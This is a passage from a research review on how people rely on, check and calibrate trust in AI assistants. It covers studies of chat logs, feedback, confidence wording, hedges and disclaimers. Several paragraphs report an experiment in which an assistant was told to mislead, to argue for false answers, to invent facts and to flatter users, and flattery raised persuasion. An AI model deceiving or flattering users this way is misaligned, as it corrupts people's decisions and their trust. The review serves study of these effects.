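In the laboratory, researchers can record clicks and searches and compare how often people check wrong and right answers. The total number of checks can't show whether checking was selective. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a person checks 30 of the 100. If six of the checks fall on wrong answers, the person is doing no better than choosing at random. If 15 do, the person has checked 75% of the wrong answers and only 19% of the right ones.

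The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Biswas and Lin. Their November 2026 study used chats that people had shared publicly (ShareChat) and chats that ChatGPT users had agreed to contribute (WildChat). The 98,007 conversations contained 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. A language model classified a user's message as "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and as "challenging" if it alleged an error or offered a different answer. About three-quarters of the pairs contained a checkable claim or recommendation that the user engaged with. Users checked or challenged 30.3% of these in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, or 28.7% overall.

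The real rate could be noticeably different. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels. If the sample is representative, about 50,000 of the 263,000 replies labelled as accepting were mislabelled, which is nearly half the number labelled as checking or challenging (about 106,000). Some of the 50,000 may be doubts that the model missed, and others may be replies that didn't engage with the answer.

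Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical help were more than twice as likely as those about writing to be in that tenth, perhaps because code that fails to run exposes an error immediately. Users who had just challenged an answer were also more likely to challenge the next one, mostly because some conversations contained more challenges throughout. Researchers therefore can't treat replies in the same conversation as if each came from a different person.

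After adjusting for factors such as topic and length, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher following answers with uncertain wording, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. Refusals were much more strongly associated with both. The study did not establish which answers were correct, so it does not show whether users questioned correct or incorrect answers.

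Chat records also omit most checking. They don't include clicks on sources or searches in another window, so a user who verified everything elsewhere and then moved on counts as accepting the answer. The recorded answers usually gave users little to click. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, although the records may have lost some links that users saw on screen.

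The analysis also omits the last answer in every conversation, because no user message follows it. That may be the answer the person acted on, or the one that made them give up on the assistant. If someone asked about ibuprofen, read the reply and went to the medicine cabinet, the records would contain no evidence that they relied on it.

### Reliance on wording alone

An experiment can isolate how people respond to an assistant's manner by hiding its answer. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Each of the three experiments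 had 50 participants, who each met more than one agent so that the researchers could compare each person's reliance across agents.

The same words had different effects in different contexts. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the agent usually expressed high confidence than when it usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10% more on answers to calculation questions. Adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of warmth by 33% and of competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a friendlier manner can improve people's opinion of an agent far more than it changes their decisions.

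Rel-A.I. measures how wording and context change people's readiness to accept an answer. Players in its game never see the answer, so they can't use their own knowledge to notice that it is wrong. The game therefore captures only part of what people do with a real assistant. Points also didn't affect players' pay, so mistakes had little consequence for them. Relying more on confidently worded answers is an improvement only if those answers are more often right.

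### Higher trust, similar behaviour

The gap between ratings and behaviour was much larger in a November 2026 study of charitable giving. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 of real money and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion.

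| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (out of 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How much the advice changed their mind (rating) | 2.92 | 2.43 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisors and said it had changed their minds somewhat more, yet donations did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person, but the trust and donation results were the same among those who did.

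The human advisors were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525, so this result doesn't mean that people generally trust AI more than human advisors. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated experts' advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures and were somewhat more willing to trust and rely on the experts' advice.

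The similar donations are also weaker evidence against reliance than they appear. The AI named an amount in 64% of conversations and the human advisors in 33%, and when they did, both suggested about £36 on average. If everyone would have given about £30 without advice, and everyone who heard a figure adopted it exactly, average donations would have risen by about £4 with the AI and £2 with a human advisor. The study could not reliably detect that £2 difference, because the margin of error for each group's average was about £4. Maier and colleagues suggest that the similar recommendations may explain the similar donations.

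A donation has no correct amount, so the study tests influence, not calibration. The unchanged donations therefore can't be classed as under-reliance or sensible resistance, nor the higher trust ratings as overtrust. The study does show that ratings are a poor substitute for observing behaviour, because a large difference in trust came with no detectable difference in what people did. The ratings may partly reflect how agreeable the advice was, since the AI affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

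Researchers could measure influence more precisely here as Choi and colleagues did, by randomly assigning advisors to suggest £20 or £60. To test calibration, they could plant a factual error, such as the wrong price for a mosquito net.

### Combining the measures

A sound study of calibration, like a planted-error experiment on a clinical aid, needs questions with known answers, randomly assigned right and wrong advice, and a comparison group without an assistant. The researchers record participants' final decisions, their confidence in each answer, and their clicks, searches and follow-up questions, and end with a short trust questionnaire.

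People's decisions show whether they relied on the right answers, and the other measures help explain why when they didn't. If people are equally confident in right and wrong answers, they need help telling them apart. If they are less confident in wrong answers but follow them anyway, they may lack an alternative or not doubt the answers enough. If they open a source that contradicts the assistant and still follow its advice, more sources are unlikely to help. The questionnaire shows whether a design that improves these decisions also makes people less willing to use the assistant, which matters if they can stop using it.

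Asking about confidence after every answer may make people more careful. Researchers can test for this by asking only a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing how often each half checks answers and follows wrong advice.

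## Feedback and repeated use

Most people ask the same assistant many questions, so they could in principle learn from experience how far to trust it, but only if they find out when its answers were wrong. The most direct way to find out is ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after making a decision. Drivers get something close to this when they see a car fail. Chatbot users often get no feedback or only an ambiguous result. For example, a job application may fail because of the assistant's advice or for unrelated reasons.

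### Five conversations with an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on what people learn with and without this feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Students in a trial run got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

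Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In all three cases, it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often people switched to its answer.

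People who are unsure may switch anyway, so Jones and colleagues compared the results with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the person's confidence in the first answer. The probability of switching by chance falls from 50% at no confidence to zero at certainty. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. Average confidence in the first experiment was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. This baseline is an assumption because no group answered twice without an assistant. People probably repeat even a guess more than half the time, which would make the true baseline lower.

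### With and without the correct answers

The first experiment had 123 students, who saw the correct answer after every conversation. The second had 128 students and was identical except that they never saw the correct answers. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Experiment 1: correct answers shown | Experiment 2: correct answers withheld |
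|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

People who received feedback relied less on an assistant that had misled them, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to reliance. Even with feedback, 61% followed an assistant that had failed four times, well above the 40% baseline. The students in that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their opinion of the assistant had fallen further than their reliance on it.

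However, feedback did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The assistant's last answer in Experiment 1 was right for about half of the participants, regardless of its earlier record. Across the three groups, people adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Seeing the assistant fail had made people less likely to accept its advice in general, which is a sensible response to a bad assistant but a change in acceptance bias rather than discrimination.

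The students without feedback did notice some errors. Their first conversation was about a question they felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. Afterwards they also rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the other two. Yet in the last conversation, which was about a question they did not feel sure about, they followed all three equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

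### A first mistake after a good record

Participants may differ between experiments run at different times, so the third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made persuasion much harder, because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was now about 3%.

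Half of the design replaced the conversation with a hint, a single message that named an answer and gave no reasons.

| | Adopted the wrong answer after a record of right answers | Adopted the wrong answer after a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers withheld | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
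| Hint, correct answers withheld | 19% | 16% |

Every switch in this table counts as over-reliance. Feedback protected people from the bad assistant, but it seems to have made them more likely to follow the good assistant's first mistake, which 67% did with feedback and 38% did without. The planned tests did not include this comparison, but with about 50 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

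Those 67% had good reason to defer, so it would be harsh to call them careless. The assistant had just been right four times out of four, including twice when it contradicted an answer they had felt sure of. Their own certainty was also a poor guide. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A run of successes makes the next failure harder to catch, and feedback cannot help until after that failure.

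Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but a good record made both more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how much the record affected switching. People may therefore treat an assistant much like a gauge that has proved accurate or inaccurate, with conversation adding its own persuasive effect. The experiment gives little support to the idea that people develop a special trust in an assistant by talking to it repeatedly.

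### Human advisors and first impressions

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults online. Of these, 263 made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or one of the remaining participants. All the decision-makers saw the correct answers. The researchers assigned the answers that both human and AI advisors had to argue for, so that an advisor was right either every time or half the time.

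Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. In the last conversation, 90% adopted the AI's answer after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

The human advisors were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they had not chosen, so this is not a fair comparison between AI and human expertise. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A person who hears the right answer defended with incorrect physics may give the advisor little credit for it.

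People relied more on the AI than on a human advisor from the first conversation, before either had a track record. When they disagreed with the advisor, they switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. After four right answers, the rate for the AI had risen only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. A comparison that better matched the share of true claims showed a rise from 74% to 90%, so right answers may increase reliance somewhat. Reliance fell more after visible mistakes than it rose after right answers. If reliance starts high and falls only when people see a failure, people who never see the failures have no reason to rely on the AI less.

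### True claims, false claims and flattery

Pooling the four experiments gives a better estimate of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In conversations where the assistant's record gave no clue to the answer, people who disagreed with the assistant switched to 81% of its right answers and 71% of its wrong ones. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.32 and a c of about −0.72. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people discriminated about as poorly but mostly resisted the advice.

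The advantage of true claims depended on how sure people were at the start. The pooled estimate was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People who ask an assistant because they don't know the answer would therefore get almost no protection against false claims. In the third experiment, true claims had no such advantage when given as bare hints, even among confident people, so arguing about a false claim may help expose it.

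Participants also could not tell error from deliberate misleading. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The second explanation was correct. The distinction matters for later reliance because a model that is bad at physics may still give sound advice on grammar, whereas one instructed to mislead may be unsafe on any subject.

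Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. When the AI flattered someone in its opening message, the odds that the person would eventually agree were about 2.5 times as high. This is a correlation, because the AI chose whom to flatter and may have picked people who already seemed to be starting to agree, although the analysis adjusted for signs of disagreement in their first message. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

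An ordinary assistant would probably mislead people less often than these percentages suggest. The researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, whereas a normal assistant may correct itself when someone objects. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and students at one US university. Participants earned nothing for right answers and had only five short conversations with the assistant. The results also depended heavily on the question. The wrong-record, no-feedback group switched 89% of the time on a question they were unsure of and 48% of the time on one they were sure of. The contrast between groups with and without feedback is more reliable than any single percentage because it appeared with both kinds of question, although only students took part without feedback.

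### How far one failure changes expectations

Even with immediate feedback, people adjust slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through 30 problems with a simulated assistant. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

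The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new expectation = (S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here p is the person's starting expectation, and S is the weight given to that expectation, measured in past answers. Someone who expects 70% accuracy, with an S of 10, should lower that expectation to 7/11, or about 64%, after one failure. On average, participants moved about half as far as the rule required, which would leave this person at about 67%.

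That average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. When estimates did change, they moved by nearly the full Bayesian amount. Changes were more likely after more surprising results. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a participant's belief stayed the same, since people may not bother to move a slider to report a change of two points. But participants who never moved the slider ended each task with estimates further from the assistant's true accuracy than participants who did.

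Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on pictures. Someone who first uses an assistant for its worst subject may therefore under-rely on it for its best one. Feedback about one subject can miscalibrate trust in another, the opposite of the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend.

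People's bids to use an AI tool also suggest slow adjustment. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

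If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the version. That value fell by 20 cents from the best version to the worst, but people's bids fell by only 6 cents. By this measure, people undervalued the best version most, so the main problem was under-reliance. But people had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have expected worse results than in the demonstration. Whether the errors had occurred on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference, although an error on an easy task might seem more alarming.

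Anthis and colleagues contrast such results with "algorithm aversion", an older finding that people abandon simple algorithms after small mistakes and penalize them more than human advisors. Jones's fourth experiment only partly fits this pattern. A mixed record reduced the AI's influence much more than human advisors' influence, yet people still followed the AI slightly more often.

Outside the laboratory, many people say that errors haven't changed their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used such models, 49% said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Only 68% had knowingly encountered a hallucination, and a few apparently lost trust when they saw an example during the survey.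 Unchanged trust may be well calibrated in someone who always expected errors or who uses the assistant only to shorten text, but the survey can't distinguish these people from those who should have adjusted their trust and didn't.

### Apologies and corrections

After a visible failure, an assistant can apologise, explain or correct itself. Restoring trust is an improvement only if the assistant has become more reliable or the failure made it look worse than it is. An apology alone is not evidence of either. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) describes earlier research in which people rated an AI system as more intelligent and likeable when it took full blame and expressed empathy. The higher intelligence ratings look more like miscalibration than repaired trust.

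This effect seems to fade with repeated failure, though most of the evidence comes from studies of robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than simpler attempts at repair do. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments in which none of these strategies restored trust to its earlier level, but the robots kept failing. That is a good result for calibration, because people were giving more weight to the robots' performance than to what they said.

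Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, found that people trusted a chatbot more when it corrected its own error than when another source did. In the study, 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally. On a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot did so and 4.76 when the web page did.

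Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves credibility. But they had no group in which Drew made no error, so the experiment shows only that trust was higher after Drew corrected itself than after an outside correction. Whether the extra trust is deserved depends on how many of its errors an assistant catches. An assistant that corrects most of its mistakes is safer to rely on than one that corrects none, but users can't tell from a single scripted correction which kind they have. The study also measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether people went on to follow Drew's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

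Showing people that a system has actually improved can repair trust while avoiding this problem. Sen and Lee cite research in which this raised people's trust above its original level. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises had not done so after repeated failures.

### Substitutes for missing feedback

People who can't find out whether an answer about their own problem was right may still learn from practice questions with known answers. The best evidence that such practice can improve discrimination comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). In that study, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI system had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in a brief animation. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. Participants learned after every judgement whether they had been correct.

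When the AI's confidence was a straightforward guide to its accuracy, people accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 90% and 18%. These averages correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to about 2.2, so people learned with practice to reject wrong answers selectively. They learned about as well when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

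The conditions in Li and Steyvers's experiment were unusually favourable. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and its confidence separated right from wrong so well that a perfect learner could have scored 97%. In Jones's experiments, the AI argued for both true and false answers, and people had only its arguments to go on, so they had no comparable clue that feedback could teach them to use. Li and Steyvers also gave feedback throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how long the skill lasts without it.

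Practice would be less informative with a more accurate assistant. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, ten practice questions will reveal no errors in about 60% of cases, and Jones's third experiment suggests that a perfect run makes people more likely to follow the next mistake. Practice questions therefore need to include some that the assistant gets wrong, and people need to be told truthfully how rare such errors are. The questions should also come from the subject on which the person wants advice, because people readily carry beliefs about an assistant from one subject to another.

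Teaching people about an assistant's weak subjects is quicker than letting them find out through use. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people written descriptions of where GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, tended to succeed and fail. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating its failures, but results varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The study had no untaught comparison group, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

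An earlier study taught people the same descriptions and found that those assisted by the model answered no more questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues point out that these results are compatible, because someone may recognise that the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. A warning that the model is weak on a subject is more useful if it also directs people to another source of help.

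Published accuracy figures could serve the same purpose. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate. Figures for each topic could also make people more selective about which answers they check. Suppose 2 of an assistant's 50 answers about vitamins are wrong, and 18 of its 50 answers about drug doses. A person who knows this can check only the answers about doses, half of the total, and still cover 18 of the 20 errors. But the figures don't help identify which of the answers about doses are wrong.

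This works only if errors cluster by topic, and they may cluster less as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who had memorised GPT-4o's one weak skill would still have had no warning of nearly nine-tenths of its errors.

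The assistant can also compensate for users who trust it too much or too little. In an experiment reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant that adapted to the user's current level of trust reduced over-reliance when trust was high and under-reliance when it was low, and users made more accurate decisions. The assistant had direct access to each user's level of trust after every interaction, which an ordinary chatbot lacks. Simple rules for estimating trust from the interaction history worked poorly.

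## Expressed uncertainty

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned to reject an AI system's wrong answers because the system stated low confidence more often when it was wrong. Chatbots can give a similar clue by expressing uncertainty, using words, numbers or highlighting to show that an answer may be wrong. The simplest form is a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" before the answer.

A hedge helps people pick out errors only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, 12 of its 20 hedged answers are wrong. If it instead hedges on 30% of its answers regardless of correctness, 6 of its 30 hedged answers are wrong, which is the same 20% error rate as for its answers overall.

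| | Selective hedges | Indiscriminate hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 20 (12 wrong) | 30 (6 wrong) |
| Unhedged answers | 80 (8 wrong) | 70 (14 wrong) |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 10% | 20% |

A user who checks only the hedged answers finds 12 errors in 20 checks with the selective version and six in 30 with the indiscriminate version, which is no better than checking answers at random. A user who rejects the 30 hedged answers in the indiscriminate version without checking them avoids six errors but loses 24 right answers. Indiscriminate hedges contain no information about individual answers, so on their own they can only make users less likely to accept answers in general.

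The chance that a hedged answer is wrong also depends on how common errors are:

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged / share of right answers hedged)

For the selective version, the odds that a hedged answer is wrong are 20/80 × 60/10 = 1.5, or a 60% chance. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and hedged just as selectively, the odds would be about 0.32, or a 24% chance. In 1,000 answers, it would hedge on 30 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so a user who rejected every hedged answer would lose about three right answers for each error avoided. A hedge from an accurate assistant is therefore a good reason to check the answer, but usually not to reject it.

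### How well models' confidence tracks accuracy

Even the selective version is slightly optimistic. Under the signal detection model, hedging on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones requires an AUC of about 0.86, just above the usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for models' confidence. A model with an AUC of 0.75 that hedged on 10% of its right answers would hedge on only about 37% of its wrong ones.

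*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

A model's stated confidence can be lower for hard questions than for easy ones and still understate the difference in accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, but states confidence of 90% and 75%. A user who takes those figures literally will check too few of the hard answers.

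Yona and colleagues propose a more modest aim, faithful uncertainty, in which a model's wording matches its internal state. The model would say "I am confident" if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I am uncertain" if it might well give a conflicting one. They think this is feasible because it depends only on information inside the model, although current models do it poorly. But even a perfectly faithful model would sound confident about a wrong answer that it gives every time.

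### What people take confidence to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 about ways of displaying a chatbot's confidence for *When Should I Trust This?*. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

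Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people often preferred words because they seemed more intuitive, and even experts misread numbers. Words are less precise, and people interpret phrases such as "very confident" in widely different ways. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, people also responded differently to the same phrase depending on how confident the agent usually sounded.

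Misreading a confidence phrase does limited harm if the assistant uses it consistently. Someone who takes "fairly sure" to mean 90%, when such answers are right 70% of the time, will trust them too much but can still distinguish them from answers the assistant calls "certain". Li and Steyvers's participants learned to make such distinctions with an overconfident AI, though they had constant feedback.

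Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and some participants saw a high or low confidence rating with it. Showing a confidence rating or sources had a small effect on people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of what was displayed with them.

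The interviewees expected that high confidence in a wrong answer would badly damage their trust, and one said it would probably put him off AI altogether. The experiment gives little support to this prediction, at least after a single error. It can't show whether confidence ratings help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because both high and low ratings appeared with right and wrong answers.

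### Hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues tested how hedges affect people's decisions when the hedges carry no information about accuracy. In their 2023 experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI assistance. The other three saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. In two of these three groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third group saw no hedges.

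People who saw AI answers with first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw answers without hedges. They did better on questions the AI got wrong and no worse on those it got right. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The group without AI scored highest, at 74.2%.

The improvement with first-person hedges is surprising because the hedges were equally common in right and wrong answers. Comparing the hedged and unhedged answers that the same group saw shows each hedge's effect more clearly.

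| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Both first-person and impersonal hedges made people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong. The first-person hedge barely changed d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the impersonal hedge may have lowered it. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they provide no evidence that a hedge helped people judge the particular answer it came with.

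The first-person group did better overall, perhaps because the hedges reminded people that the AI could be wrong, which made them check more of its answers, including unhedged ones. People in this group reported using a web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. However, the groups that saw AI answers did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall, so this explanation is uncertain. The effect may be small in everyday use, since Biswas and Lin found only slightly more checking after uncertain wording.

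Accepting fewer answers did people little harm in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, then for every 1,000 answers with a random first-person hedge, they would avoid about 8 errors but reject about 27 additional correct answers.

### Longer answers and matched wording

People struggle to tell from a model's normal explanation whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. All three models are now well behind the best. Their internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For the confidence of people who read the models'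 normal explanations, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance.

The researchers then showed 179 other people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when given long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than short ones, and least confident when given only a nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the model was. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (an AUC of 0.54) than with the nine-word statement (0.57).

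To estimate the effect of informative hedges, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the normal explanations. The result is a simulation based on real ratings, because nobody used an assistant that hedged this way throughout. It suggests that people can use a model's confidence without training when its wording conveys it.

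Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, though. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Kim's participants, by contrast, could look things up. Good hedging helps people judge an answer, but they also need another source to make a better decision.

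### Disclaimers and indirect answers

A disclaimer that appears with every answer is the extreme case of indiscriminate hedging. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer that told people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. They compared it with two other changes to GPT-4o's advice. One highlighted uncertain words in pink or red, and the other gave an argument or calculation but left people to work out the answer.

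The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the estimates, following means moving more than halfway towards the advice.

| | Logic questions: right advice | Logic questions: wrong advice | Estimates: helpful advice | Estimates: harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
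| Indirect answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

With the disclaimer, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice on the logic questions grew from 10 points to 27. The disclaimer was the same every time, so it could not show which advice was wrong, and any real improvement must have come from people reading the advice more carefully. That is plausible for logic questions, where a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument. Careful reading seems less likely to expose a bad estimate of the number of jellybeans in a jar, which may be why the improvement did not extend to that task.

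The improvement on the logic questions may also be due to chance. Each percentage for those questions is based on roughly 100 decisions or fewer, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made. Neither the increase in following correct advice nor the decrease in following incorrect advice was clearly significant on its own.

Indirect answers reduced over-reliance on both tasks, but on the estimation task, people followed helpful and harmful advice equally often. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice did. Many seem to have ignored the advice because finishing the calculation took too much effort.

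### Highlighting the doubtful parts

An assistant may have good grounds for some claims in an answer and poor grounds for others, and highlighting could direct people to the claims that need checking. In Bo's experiment, however, highlighting reduced acceptance of right advice on the logic questions by 14 points and of wrong advice by 18, so its main effect was that people accepted less advice of both kinds. It was also the only change that significantly lowered all three ratings of the advice: its accuracy, its helpfulness and how confident it made people feel.

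Bo and colleagues used colour to highlight words to which the model had assigned a low probability, but a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. A model may split its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, and so give each a low probability. It may also give a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

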